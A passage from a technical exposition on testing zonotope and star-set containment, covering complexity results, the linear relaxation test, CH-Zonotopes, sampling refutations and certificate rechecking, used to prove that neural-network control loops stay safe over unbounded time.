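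u·(x − ȳ) > λ·h.

The constraints are linear, but u·x is a product of two unknowns, so this is no longer a linear program. If the outer set is an H-polytope, u only has to range over the rows of H, which are known, so u·x is linear in x.

### Why zonotope in zonotope is hard

Deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, even though zonotopes are symmetric and have short descriptions. Sadraddini and Tedrake left open in 2019 whether an exact test could avoid listing vertices or faces. Kulmburg and Althoff proved the coNP-completeness result in 2021 by a reduction from a norm-maximisation problem already known to be hard.

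The hardness proof first turns containment into an optimisation problem. Z₁ lies inside Z₂ exactly when the largest value of the zonotope norm ‖p − c₂‖ over all p in Z₁ is at most 1, where c₂ is the centre of Z₂ and the norm is the one defined by Z₂. A norm is convex, so its maximum over Z₁ occurs at a vertex, and Z₁ can have exponentially many vertices. If Z₁ is a cube with the same centre as Z₂, it fits exactly when its half-side is at most r, the half-side of the largest such cube inside Z₂. Repeated halving with a fast containment test would therefore find r, and it remains to show that finding r is hard.

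Bodlaender and colleagues showed in 1990 that it is NP-hard to compute R, the largest value of |x₁| + ... + |x_n| over a parallelotope Π = { x : |v_i·x| ≤ 1 for i = 1, ..., n }, where the vectors v_i are linearly independent.

R also determines the largest cube that fits inside Π*, the convex hull of the 2n points v₁, −v₁, ..., v_n, −v_n. In direction x, a cube with half-side s extends s(|x₁| + ... + |x_n|), and Π* extends max |v_i·x|. If we scale x so that the extent of Π* equals 1, x lies on the boundary of Π. The cube then fits exactly when s(|x₁| + ... + |x_n|) ≤ 1 for every such x, so the largest half-side is ρ = 1/R. Testing whether a cube lies inside a V-polytope is therefore hard.

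But Π* is generally not a zonotope. Kulmburg and Althoff therefore build a zonotope one dimension higher, as the Minkowski sum of 2n line segments. For every v_i, one segment runs from the origin to (v_i, α) and another to (−v_i, α), where α is a small positive height. Each point of the zonotope at height β ≤ α is a weighted sum of the segments' upper endpoints, with nonnegative weights that add up to β/α. The slice at that height is therefore Π* scaled by β/α, so the zonotope is a cone over Π* near its lowest point.

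The zonotope is 2nα high and its centre is at height nα. If α is small enough, the largest centred cube is limited by the tapering ends rather than by the sides. The bottom face of a cube with half-side r is at height nα − r, so it must fit into Π* scaled by (nα − r)/α. This gives

r = (nα − r)ρ/α, and hence r = nαρ/(α + ρ).

So r determines ρ, and ρ determines R. For example, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Then Π is the square [−1, 1]², with R = 2, and Π* is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, with ρ = 0.5. With α = 1/8, the formula gives r = 0.2. The bottom face of this cube is at height 0.05, where the slice is the diamond scaled to 0.4, and the face's corner (0.2, 0.2) lies on the scaled diamond's edge.

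The original proof uses the same vectors as the generators of Π and as the normals of its faces, which is correct only if the vectors are orthonormal. The argument needs the face normals, which one matrix inversion gives.

Replacing R_k with its bounding box is sound, but it does not make the exact containment test easy, because the inner set in this construction is already a cube. Only restricting the form of the outer set can do that, and a modest simplification is not enough. The outer zonotope in the reduction already has only 2n generators in n + 1 dimensions, fewer than two per dimension.

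Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally make the test easier either. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, study the smallest factor by which the outer set must be scaled about its centre to contain the inner one. They show that for ellipsotopes, a family that includes zonotopes and ellipsoids, even approximating this factor is hard in most cases unless P = NP. For zonotopes, the next section describes a linear relaxation that works well in practice.

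### What a low dimension buys

These results assume the dimension can grow without limit, but a given control loop has a fixed number of state variables. In a fixed dimension n, a program can list the facets of the outer zonotope, which are its (n − 1)-dimensional faces, and use the fast test. Each facet is parallel to n − 1 generators, so its normal is perpendicular to them, and each choice of n − 1 generators gives at most two opposite facets. A zonotope with m generators therefore has up to 2·C(m, n−1) facets. For the hexagon, this is 2·C(3, 1) = 6.

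| State dimension n | Generators m | Facets, at most | Facets, at most, with 320 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 640 |
| 4 | 40 | 19,760 | 10.8 million |
| 6 | 60 | 10.9 million | 54 billion |

For each normal d, the program compares two sums. The inner zonotope fits in that direction and its opposite if

|d·(c₁ − c₂)| + Σ|d·g| over the inner generators ≤ Σ|d·g| over the outer generators.

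An exact containment test takes little computation with two or three state variables. With six, it is still manageable for 60 generators, but not for the 320 that a small network can add in ten steps. Order reduction helps by lowering the number of generators. A six-dimensional zonotope with 18 generators has at most 17,136 facets, so an analyst who reduces a set to that size and continues the run from the reduced set can test whether a later reach set falls inside it.

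The alternative is to list the vertices of the inner zonotope and test whether each lies in the outer one. A zonotope with 60 generators in six dimensions has at most 11 million vertices, far fewer than its 2⁶⁰ sign patterns. But testing each vertex requires solving a linear program, whereas testing a facet takes only two sums. Vertex enumeration therefore makes sense mainly when the inner set has far fewer generators than the outer one.

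### Why enumeration is hard to beat

Both methods take time roughly proportional to m^(n−1), so each additional state variable multiplies the work by about m. A better algorithm would limit the rapid growth to a factor that depends only on n, such as the 2ⁿ in 2ⁿ·m³. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable, and they include some questions about ReLU networks. For example, a program can decide in time (n+1)ⁿ times a polynomial whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

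Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that zonotope containment almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm with the dimension as the parameter. They prove that non-containment is W[1]-hard in the dimension, so it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody expects such algorithms. One of these problems is finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, with k as the parameter.

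Their proof uses a correspondence between zonotopes and networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms,

g(x) = Σ max(0, a_i·x) − Σ max(0, b_j·x).

The first sum is the support function of the zonotope formed by adding the segments from 0 to each a_i, and the second is the support function of the zonotope formed the same way from the b_j. The first zonotope lies inside the second exactly when g is never positive. For instance, the segment from 0 to (1, 1) lies inside the unit square, and max(0, x₁ + x₂) never exceeds max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). If the segment runs to (2, 1) instead, g(1, 0) = 2 − 1 = 1, so containment fails. An exact containment test is therefore a verification problem for a neural network with one hidden neuron per generator, and a complete network verifier can decide it.

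Froese and colleagues then encode a graph problem in such a network. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the problem is to decide whether it contains one node of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node. The numbers representing nodes have distinct pairwise sums, so a hidden neuron that receives only the sum of two inputs can identify the pair and raise the network's output if the graph connects the two nodes. The output reaches its maximum only when all k selected nodes are connected to each other. Removing the constant terms requires one additional input, so the dimension is k + 1.

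The small dimension gives a sharper result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that deciding whether a formula with v variables and three literals per clause is satisfiable takes time exponential in v. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm decides zonotope containment in time ρ(n)·N^o(n), where n is the dimension, N is the input length and ρ is any function. The exponent of N must therefore grow in proportion to the dimension, as it does for enumeration, which is why Froese and colleagues call enumeration essentially optimal.

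"Essentially" still allows for a faster algorithm. The theorem excludes an exponent that grows like √n but not one of n/2, and an exponent of n/2 would greatly reduce the running time at six dimensions and 60 generators. The theorem also concerns the worst case, while reach sets from a particular loop may be much easier to test.

### Exact algorithms on real machines

Kulmburg and Althoff timed vertex and facet enumeration in MATLAB on a laptop with 24 GB of memory, using random pairs of n-dimensional zonotopes with 2n generators each. Vertex enumeration took up to 120 seconds at n = 6. Facet enumeration was typically fast in low dimensions but produced no results beyond n = 10, where they estimated that it would need about 800 GB of memory.

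The memory limit comes more from the implementation than from the method. The program computes all the inequalities before testing any. At n = 11, a zonotope with 22 generators has at most 1.3 million facets, and the finished list would take little more than 0.1 GB, so the memory estimate must come from intermediate results or a larger test case. Computing, testing and discarding one normal at a time would need almost no memory, although the running time would still grow exponentially with n.

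Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff (2024), in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, improve vertex enumeration by skipping vertices known to lie inside the outer set. Their search fixes the signs of the inner generators one at a time, starting with the generator that is longest in the outer set's norm. At each stage it computes the norm of the partial sum, including the difference between the centres. If this norm exceeds 1, the partial sum gives a point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set, and the search stops. Otherwise, the search adds the norms of the remaining generators. If the total is at most 1, every choice of the remaining signs gives a point inside the outer set, so the search abandons that branch.

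Suppose the hexagon is the outer set and the inner zonotope has the same centre and generators (1, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). Their norms are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, which sum to 1.05, so the search has to branch. After choosing (1, 0) + (0, 0.6), the norm is 0.5 and the remaining generator can add at most 0.25, so the search skips both sign patterns below this branch. After choosing (1, 0) − (0, 0.6), the norm is 0.8, so the search has to check both patterns below that branch. In total, it checks four of the eight sign patterns and confirms containment.

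On random zonotopes with ten generators in five dimensions, the search took about 0.47 seconds on average. Kulmburg and colleagues also used it to confirm that a quadrotor reaches a target region. The final reach set had 600 generators, and the test took 0.84 seconds. This example is favourable because the target constrains only three of the twelve state variables. The target is also an ellipsoid, so each norm comes from a formula instead of a linear program.

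The containment test that closes a run is harder, because the reach set must fit inside the earlier one in every state dimension. The worst case for the search is when most of the inner set's vertices lie close to the outer set's boundary, as they do for successive reach sets of a loop that is settling. Testing against an older, larger set leaves more room, so the search can abandon branches sooner.

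### Testing against a union

A reach set may fall inside the union of earlier sets without falling inside any single one. Containment in a union is harder to test because the union need not be convex, so checking only the vertices is unsound. For example, both ends of [0.5, 2.5] lie in [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3], but the point 1.5 does not.

Sadraddini and Tedrake give an exact mixed-integer test for a related condition, that the inner set lies inside at least one of N H-polytopes. One binary variable per polytope selects the outer set. If the inner set is already known, testing each polytope separately is simpler, so the formulation is useful mainly when the inner set is still a design variable. The test fails on every run where only several outer sets together contain the inner set, as in the previous section, where [0.5, 2.5] lay inside [0, 2] ∪ [1, 3] but inside neither interval.

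Users of the mixed-integer test should not relax its binary variables to save time. If the variables can take values between 0 and 1, the test proves only that the inner set lies inside the convex hull of the N polytopes, and the tool did not propagate that hull.

Testing exactly whether a set lies inside a union of sets is coNP-hard even if every set is a box. Take a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations, let the inner set be the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and give each clause a box. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false only at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, so its box is x₁ ≤ 1/2, x₂ ≥ 1/2, x₃ ≤ 1/2. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding corner of the cube lies in none of the boxes. If no assignment does, rounding any point of the cube to a corner gives an assignment that violates some clause, and that clause's box contains the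 point. The boxes therefore cover the cube exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

A program can subtract the outer sets from the inner set one after another. Removing [0, 2] from [0.5, 2.5] leaves the part above 2, and removing [1, 3] from that leaves nothing. In higher dimensions, removing an H-polytope with q inequalities splits the remainder into at most q pieces, each violating one of the inequalities. The inner set can be a star because each cut only adds a constraint, but the outer sets' inequalities must be known. Ten boxes in four dimensions allow up to 8¹⁰ (about a billion) combinations of violated inequalities, but most are usually empty and can be discarded early. If the inner set is full-dimensional, the program can also discard leftover pieces with zero volume, because a closed union that misses any point of the inner set also misses a region with positive volume.

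### Sets that are not convex

Some tools store a non-convex set as a single object instead of a long list of pieces. A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope with extra coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. With b of these binary coefficients, it can represent a union of up to 2^b constrained zonotopes, so it is suited to handling undecided ReLUs exactly.

A hybrid zonotope's description stays compact, but the set is hard to analyse. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) explains that even checking whether it contains a single point means solving a mixed-integer feasibility problem, which is NP-complete, although solvers often settle it faster than a full optimisation. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) notes that a hybrid zonotope without binary coefficients is a constrained zonotope, so containment is at least as hard as it is for stars. It is probably harder still when the outer set is a hybrid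 zonotope, because checking that a given point lies outside is already difficult. Hybrid zonotopes are more useful as inner sets. If the outer set is an H-polytope, the test needs one support-function value per inequality, each found by solving a mixed-integer program to optimality.

Polynomial zonotopes represent curved sets by allowing products of coefficients, such as α₁α₂ or α₁², to multiply a generator. Even testing such a set against a single inequality is hard in general, because it requires maximizing a polynomial over a cube. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about checking whether such a set intersects another. The usual method encloses the set in a simpler one and splits the original set where the enclosure is too loose, but the paper gives examples in which an accurate answer takes too many splits to be practical.

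An analyst who propagates polynomial zonotopes can still enclose the latest set in an ordinary zonotope before the test, but enclosing the outer set this way would invalidate the test. If R_0 is a box, it is again the simplest outer set. Direct containment tests between curved sets are at an early stage. *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (2026) derives conditions under which one constrained polynomial zonotope lies inside another, and leaves their use for computing invariant sets to future work.

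## Run a fast test that never wrongly reports containment

The reach sets of a neural control loop are usually zonotopes or stars with many generators, and exact containment tests are slow when the outer set has this form. The standard substitute is a linear program that Sadraddini and Tedrake published in 2019. It never wrongly reports containment, but it can fail when the inner set does lie inside the outer one. Such failures were rare in experiments with zonotopes.

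### The linear program for zonotopes

Let the inner zonotope consist of the points c₁ + Gα and the outer one of the points c₂ + Hβ, with all coefficients between −1 and 1. The inner zonotope lies inside the outer one exactly when every α has a matching β such that

Hβ = Gα + c₁ − c₂.

The matching β may depend on α in any way, and this freedom makes the exact problem hard. The linear program considers only one kind of dependence, β = X(α, 1), where X is a fixed matrix and (α, 1) is the vector α with a 1 appended. The match holds for every α if

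HX = [G, c₁ − c₂],

where the right-hand side is the inner generator matrix with the difference of the centres as an additional column. The entries of X(α, 1) stay between −1 and 1 if the absolute values in each row of X add up to at most 1. The proof that such an X implies containment takes two lines:

c₁ + Gα = c₂ + [G, c₁ − c₂](α, 1) = c₂ + HX(α, 1),

|entry i of X(α, 1)| ≤ |x_i1| + ... + |x_i,m+1| ≤ 1.

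Every point of the inner zonotope is therefore the outer centre plus a permitted combination of the outer generators.

To find X, the program minimises a number t subject to the equations above and the condition that no absolute row sum exceeds t. This becomes a linear program once each entry of X is written as the difference of two non-negative variables. Its optimum, the linear relaxation value, is an upper bound on the exact scaling factor, which is the smallest factor by which the outer zonotope must be scaled about its centre to contain the inner one. A value of at most 1 therefore proves containment. The solver need not reach the optimum, because any X that satisfies the equations and has absolute row sums of at most 1 is enough to prove containment.

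For two zonotopes with 320 generators each in six dimensions, X has 320 × 321 = 102,720 entries and has to satisfy 1,926 equations. Ordinary solvers can handle a problem of this size, even though the outer zonotope can have 54 billion facets.

Treating the difference of centres as one more generator of the inner zonotope doesn't change whether the outer zonotope contains it. The outer zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so if it contains the inner zonotope, it also contains the inner zonotope's mirror image through that centre and, by convexity, everything between the two. Kulmburg and colleagues prove in their approximability paper that the exact scaling factor stays the same.

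### The square in the hexagon

Take the hexagon with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) as the outer set, and a square with half-width s and the same centre as the inner set. The square's generators are (s, 0) and (0, s), so X has three rows and two columns, leaving out the column for the centres, which is zero. If the third row is (a, b), the equations force the first row to be (s − a, −b) and the second to be (−a, s − b). The absolute values in these two rows add up to

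|s − a| + |a| + |b| + |s − b| ≥ 2s,

so at least one of the two row sums is s or more. Setting a = b = 0 achieves exactly s. The linear relaxation value is therefore s, and the program confirms containment for s ≤ 1.

This is also the exact answer, because the hexagon requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 and the square's corner (s, −s) satisfies that constraint only if s ≤ 1.

Testing against the outer set's bounding box instead of the set itself can give a wrong answer. For example, a square with s = 1.5 fits inside the box, [−2, 2]², but its corner (1.5, −1.5) has x₁ − x₂ = 3 and lies outside the hexagon. The box test would report containment, while the linear program gives 1.5.

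The value depends on the inner set's position as well as its size. A square with half-width 0.5 centred at (0.5, 0.5) has the value 0.5, because the hexagon's long generator (1, 1) covers the displacement. The same square centred at (0.5, −0.5) has the value 1, because the displacement then uses the same two generators as the square itself. In this position, the square's corner (1, −1) touches the hexagon's boundary.

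### Success proves containment, failure proves nothing

Sadraddini and Tedrake give a three-dimensional example in which containment holds but the linear program fails to confirm it. Both zonotopes are centred at the origin. The inner generators are (5, −4, 4), (−1, −2, −1) and (2, 2, −4), and the outer ones are (4, −3, 1), (0, 0, −4), (−4, 0, −5), (1, 4, −1) and (0, 1, −3). The outer zonotope has ten pairs of opposite facets, few enough to check by hand. Both zonotopes extend exactly 8 from the origin along one facet normal, the second coordinate axis, and the inner one extends less than the outer along the other nine. The exact scaling factor is therefore 1. The linear program succeeds only after the inner zonotope shrinks to 0.9915 of its size, so it gives a scaling factor of about 1.009. The pair is a good test case because code that reports containment here is not solving the linear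 program correctly.

The condition is therefore sufficient for containment but not necessary. Kulmburg and Althoff's 2021 complexity paper mistakenly calls it necessary but not sufficient, and Kulmburg and colleagues make the same mistake in their 2024 paper on search-based tests. An engineer who took that wording literally would discard valid proofs and treat every failed test as proof that containment does not hold.

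### Stars and other AH-polytopes

The same idea works for stars, with inequalities in place of row sums. Let the inner star be { c + Vα : Cα ≤ d } and the outer one { ȳ + Yq : Hq ≤ h }. The test looks for matrices Γ and Λ and a vector β, with no negative entries in Λ, such that

V = YΓ, c − ȳ = Yβ, ΛC = HΓ, Λd ≤ h − Hβ.

Sadraddini and Tedrake define β with the opposite sign. Given an inner point with coefficients α, set q = Γα + β. The first two equations give ȳ + Yq = c + Vα, so q describes the same point. The other two conditions give

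Hq = ΛCα + Hβ ≤ Λd + Hβ ≤ h,

so q satisfies the outer star's constraints. Λ combines the inner constraints as it did for an outer H-polytope. For zonotopes, the constraints only keep every coefficient between −1 and 1, and the conditions reduce to the row sums of [Γ, β], which is the matrix X from before.

To see how the multipliers work, let the inner star be the hexagon cut by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and the outer star the same hexagon cut by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. Both use the same generators, so Γ is the identity and β is zero. The seventh constraint is α₁ + α₂ + 2α₃ ≤ 2 for the inner star and α₁ + α₂ + 2α₃ ≤ 3 for the outer one. Setting Λ to the identity then proves containment. The proof depends on the inner star's extra constraint, because the uncut hexagon reaches x₁ + x₂ = 4 and does not fit inside the outer star.

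The star program is larger. Two stars with 320 coefficients and 940 constraints each, as in the ten-step example from the first section, give Λ about 884,000 entries and Γ another 102,000. If the outer set is a zonotope, the analyst can try a smaller problem first by dropping all the inner star's constraints except the bounds on single coefficients. This is sound because dropping constraints can only enlarge the inner set, so if the enlarged set fits inside the outer one, the original does too.

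The test can also be much more conservative on stars than on zonotopes. Sadraddini and Tedrake add a triangle to a thin box, compute the inequalities of the sum, and test whether this polygon lies inside the same sum stored as an AH-polytope. The two sets are identical, but the test fails until the inner copy is shrunk to about 0.68 of its size. If both copies had been stored in the same form, identity matrices would have proved containment. Reach sets from the same tool share a form, but their lists of coefficients differ from step to step, so the good results for zonotopes may not hold for stars.

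The theorem is exact when the columns of Y are linearly independent, but in that case the outer star's inequalities are easy to compute anyway. The test is also sound for constrained zonotopes, whose equations make the set of permitted coefficients flat. But if the outer set is flat too, the equation V = YΓ can fail even though containment holds, so the analyst should first use the equations to eliminate coefficients.

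### How far the value can be from the truth

For zonotopes, Kulmburg and colleagues prove that

r ≤ linear relaxation value ≤ √m · r,

where r is the exact scaling factor and m is the number of inner generators, counting the difference of centres as one if it is not zero. A value above √m therefore refutes containment. With 320 generators and a common centre this limit is about 18, so the theorem leaves a wide range in which a failure is inconclusive.

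The measured errors are far smaller. Sadraddini and Tedrake generated more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with up to 12 generators each. They compared the largest scaling of the inner set that the program confirms with the largest that actually fits. The shortfall was below 1 per cent for nearly 98 per cent of the zonotopes and never exceeded 10 per cent, although it grew slightly with the dimension. An inner set with 10 per cent to spare would therefore have passed in all these trials. They found no example of a shortfall in two dimensions. Kulmburg and Althoff repeated the measurement in up to 15 dimensions and found that the average shortfall was still small.

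These were random zonotopes, whereas consecutive reach sets have many nearly parallel generators. When the loop settles, consecutive sets are also almost the same size, so even a 1 per cent loss can determine whether the run proves containment.

The test is exact when the outer zonotope is a parallelotope, meaning that its generator matrix H is square and invertible. The equations then have only one solution, X = H⁻¹[G, c₁ − c₂]. The scaling factor is the largest absolute row sum of X, so the analyst can compute it without a solver.

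For other outer sets, the solver's dual solution can show that the value is exact. It consists of one direction y_j for each column of [G, c₁ − c₂]. Kulmburg and colleagues prove that if all these directions are equal up to sign, the linear relaxation value equals the exact factor. If the value is also above 1, the common direction y shows where the inner zonotope sticks out:

|y·(c₁ − c₂)| + Σ|y·g| > Σ|y·h|,

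where the first sum runs over the inner generators g and the second over the outer generators h. For the square with s = 1.5, the direction is (1, −1), in which the square extends 3 and the hexagon 2. Even when the directions differ, it takes little computation to try each of them in this inequality. One success refutes containment.

The conditions remain linear if the outer generators have fixed directions but unknown lengths s_j. After rescaling, row j of the matrix must sum to at most s_j instead of 1. Kulmburg and colleagues use this to search for a set that a controlled linear system returns to at the end of a fixed period. For a four-vehicle platoon with eight state variables, their zonotope version took 19 seconds, compared with 21,875 seconds for an earlier method. This formulation does not carry over directly to neural loops. Their plant is linear and they design the controller in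 the same optimisation, whereas a trained network's reach set depends on the lengths s_j in a more complicated way.

### Sets built for a cheap test

A tool that can choose the shape of the outer set can avoid the linear program. Müller and colleagues designed the CH-Zonotope for this purpose. They consider the linear program intractable beyond about 50 dimensions, and their equilibrium (repeated-layer) networks produce sets with up to 800.

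A CH-Zonotope is the sum of a zonotope and a box whose sides are parallel to the axes:

{ a + Aν + diag(b)η : all entries of ν and η between −1 and 1 }.

The outer set must have a square, invertible matrix A. It therefore has up to twice as many generators as a parallelotope, which allows a tighter fit. The inner set, with centre a′, matrix A′ and box half-widths b′, can have any number of generators. The test first covers the inner box and the difference of centres with the outer box. In each coordinate this leaves

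r = max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b).

The matrix A then has to cover both the inner generators and the remainder, so the inner set lies inside if every entry of

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹diag(r)|1

is at most 1, where 1 is the vector of ones and the bars take absolute values entry by entry. In terms of the linear program, this formula writes down one valid X instead of searching for the best. Whenever the CH-Zonotope test succeeds, the linear program would too, but the converse does not hold.

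The hexagon is a CH-Zonotope with (1, 1) and (1, 0) as the columns of A and b = (0, 1). For a square with half-width s ≤ 1 stored as a box, the formula gives 0 and s, so the test confirms every square that fits. If the square is instead stored as two generators with an empty box, the formula gives s and 2s, and the test can't confirm containment for any s above 0.5. An implementation should therefore move axis-parallel generators into the box before testing.

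To keep the outer set in the required form, the tool regularly replaces its generators and continues from the enlarged set. It chooses an invertible matrix Ã, computes the coefficients c = |Ã⁻¹A|1, and multiplies column i of Ã by c_i. If A contains the hexagon's three generators and Ã the two axis directions, then c = (2, 2) and the result is the hexagon's bounding box. The paper's text correctly scales the columns of Ã, but its displayed formula scales the rows, which is not sound in general.

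Müller and colleagues confirmed containment for all 100 test images on each of seven networks. A control loop usually has far fewer dimensions, so the linear program is often fast enough for its greater accuracy to justify the extra time. The CH-Zonotope test is more useful as a first pass when each reach set must be compared with many earlier ones. With 320 inner generators in six dimensions, it needs about 12,000 multiplications once A⁻¹ is known.

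### Looking for a point outside

When the linear relaxation value is above 1, either the containment is false or the test was too weak to prove it. A single point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set shows that the containment is false, and several methods search for such points.

Kulmburg and Althoff use MATLAB's surrogate optimisation to maximise the outer zonotope's norm over the vertices of the inner one. The solver evaluates the norm at random points, fits an approximation that is quick to compute, and uses it to choose the next points. Each evaluation solves a small linear program, and they allow 500 evaluations. The search disproves containment as soon as it finds a vertex with a norm above 1. If it finds none, it stops only at the evaluation limit, and containment remains unproven. In their runs with 2n generators in n dimensions, the linear-programming containment test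 was faster when containment held and the search was faster when it did not, so they recommend running both in parallel.

Kulmburg and colleagues use two random sampling methods, which can refute containment but cannot confirm it. One assigns random signs to the inner generators and tests the resulting point. The other picks n − 1 of the outer generators at random, computes the facet normal they determine, and compares how far the two sets extend in that direction. This second method needs no linear program.

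A third method, based on a theorem by Shenmaier, attaches a confidence level to a search that finds nothing. Suppose the tool draws N points uniformly from the outer set, derives a direction from each, and never finds the inner set extending more than 1 − ε times as far as the outer one. If containment were false, this would happen with a probability of at most

(1 − (ε/(2 + ε))ⁿ)^N.

In six dimensions with ε = 0.2, the base differs from 1 by one part in 1.8 million, so 99 per cent confidence takes about 8 million samples. With ε = 0.05 it takes about 22 billion. The confidence level is a probability over the random draws only, since for two given sets containment either holds or does not. Kulmburg and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a lower bound on the probability that containment holds.

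*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a search with a much better worst-case guarantee. The outer set can be any convex body, as long as a program can decide whether a given point is inside it. The algorithm first changes coordinates so that the inner generators are spread roughly evenly over all directions. It then draws a random Gaussian direction and gives each generator a coefficient according to how well it aligns with that direction, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The algorithm records the point of the inner zonotope that these coefficients define. Next it shortens the generators that were strongly aligned, adjusts the coordinates again and repeats. One run has on the order of log log d rounds in d dimensions, after which the algorithm checks whether the recorded points are inside the outer set.

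After about d·log⁴d·log(1/δ) independent runs, the algorithm has either found a point outside or reports that the inner zonotope lies inside the outer set scaled up by

(2/η)·√(d/log d).

The probability of a false report is at most δ. Eisenbrand and colleagues' factor does not grow with the number of generators, unlike the linear program's factor of √m. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on their factor by more than a constant multiple if it can only test whether single points belong to the outer set.

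If the algorithm finds a point of the inner set outside the outer set, this disproves containment, however the point was found. A positive report cannot complete a safety proof, because it concerns a scaled-up copy of the outer set, which the tool did not propagate. The analyst could enlarge the inner set by the same factor beforehand so that the report would apply to the original pair. But the theorem states only that some constant η exists, without giving its value, and the inner set would have to be much smaller than the outer one to pass. The report could also still be false; more runs make this less likely, but the result remains statistical however small δ is.

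### Three outcomes

Together, the linear program and a search for outside points leave three possibilities.

| Outcome | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | a matrix X with row sums of at most 1 | recheck X; the run has closed |
| Refuted | a direction in which the inner set extends further | test another outer set or continue the run |
| Undecided | neither | run an exact search if affordable, otherwise continue |

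A tool should distinguish pairs for which containment is false from pairs it could not decide. More computing time on the first kind is wasted, but an undecided pair may be worth an exact test.

The direction y is the best evidence to keep for a refutation, rather than the point. The linear program that computes the point's norm also gives y in its dual solution. A reviewer can use y to confirm the refutation by evaluating two sums.

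### Rechecking the certificate

Solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small constraint violations, so a reported value of 0.9999999 does not by itself prove containment. But the matrix X is a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver.

Let X̃ be the matrix that the solver returned. It usually misses the equations slightly, leaving a residual

E = [G, c₁ − c₂] − HX̃.

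To remove the residual E, the test collects n linearly independent outer generators in a square matrix B and adds B⁻¹E to the rows of X̃ that belong to these generators. The resulting matrix X satisfies HX = [G, c₁ − c₂] exactly. Its absolute row sums exceed those of X̃ by at most the row sums of |B⁻¹E|. If the absolute row sums of X are still at most 1, this proves containment. The outer set covers the residual in the same way that a CH-Zonotope's matrix A covers what its box could not.

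Every floating-point number is a fraction, so a program can do this check in exact rational arithmetic. The example with 320 generators takes about 600,000 multiplications and one 6 × 6 matrix inversion. Interval arithmetic is faster, and it is equally rigorous if it rounds every bound outwards.

Suppose each entry of E is at most 10⁻⁸ and the absolute values in each row of B⁻¹ add up to at most 10. With 321 columns, the correction adds at most 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ to a row sum. A row sum of 0.9999 is therefore safe, but 0.99999 may not be. Long generators pointing in clearly different directions keep the entries of B⁻¹ small. If the outer set is flat, no suitable B exists, and even a tiny residual can point out of the set. The analyst then has to express both sets in fewer coordinates before running the test.

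For stars, the check must also account for the mismatch HΓ − ΛC that remains after it corrects Γ and β in the same way and sets any negative entries of Λ to zero. If the inner coefficients satisfy |α_i| ≤ a_i, a row of this mismatch with entries ρ_i can raise the left-hand side of its constraint by at most Σ|ρ_i|a_i. The check adds this amount to the corresponding entry of Λd before comparing the sum with the matching entry of h − Hβ.

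The certificate covers only the two stored sets. If the reachability tool rounded to nearest instead of outwards when it computed them, they may not enclose all reachable states, and no check of X can detect this.

A value of exactly 1, which occurs whenever a reach set equals the outer set, leaves no room for the correction. For example, the loop x⁺ = w with |w| ≤ 0.1 has R₁ = R₂ = [−0.1, 0.1]. If both intervals are stored with identical numbers, X = 1 passes an exact check. But if outward rounding makes R₂ larger in the last digit, the stored R₂ is not contained in the stored R₁. The analyst can create a margin by continuing the run from a slightly larger set. If that set is [−0.11, 0.11], the next set is [−0.1, 0.1] and the value is about 0.91.

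As a loop settles, consecutive reach sets become closer in size, so testing each set against the previous one leaves less room for rounding. In the running example, x⁺ = 0.4x + w, the reach sets have half-widths 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.22 and 0.188. Testing each against the previous one gives the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.73 and 0.85, which continue to rise towards 1. Testing the same sets against R₀ gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.22 and 0.188, which leaves more room for rounding at every step.

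## When enclosure error outgrows the loop's contraction

The exact reach sets of the running example have half-widths 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.22. A tool that encloses the network's output instead of computing it exactly produces larger sets. If each step adds more excess width than the loop's contraction removes, the computed sets grow even though every real trajectory settles. No containment test can then prove unbounded-time safety, because no later set lies inside an earlier one.

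### The recursion

Let r be the radius of the current reach set around the point where the loop settles. In one dimension this is the half-width of an interval, and in several it is the factor by which a fixed reference shape, such as a box, must be scaled to contain the set. The next computed radius is then roughly

r⁺ = Lr + δ.

L covers everything that grows in proportion to the set, which includes the loop's own contraction and much of the enclosure error. δ covers what stays the same size however small the set is, mainly the disturbance. The next set lies inside the current one exactly when Lr + δ ≤ r. With δ > 0, this requires L below 1 and

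r ≥ δ/(1 − L).

If both conditions hold, the run closes after one step. If either fails, each set is larger than the one before it. The radii grow without limit if L ≥ 1. If L < 1, they rise towards δ/(1 − L), so the run stays bounded but still does not close.

Three consecutive radii are enough to estimate both constants:

L = (r₂ − r₁)/(r₁ − r₀) and δ = r₁ − Lr₀.

The exact radii 1, 0.5 and 0.3 give L = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, as they should.

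### One loop, three values of L

The running example is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with u = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x) and |w| ≤ 0.1. The exact control is u = −0.8x, so L = 0.4.

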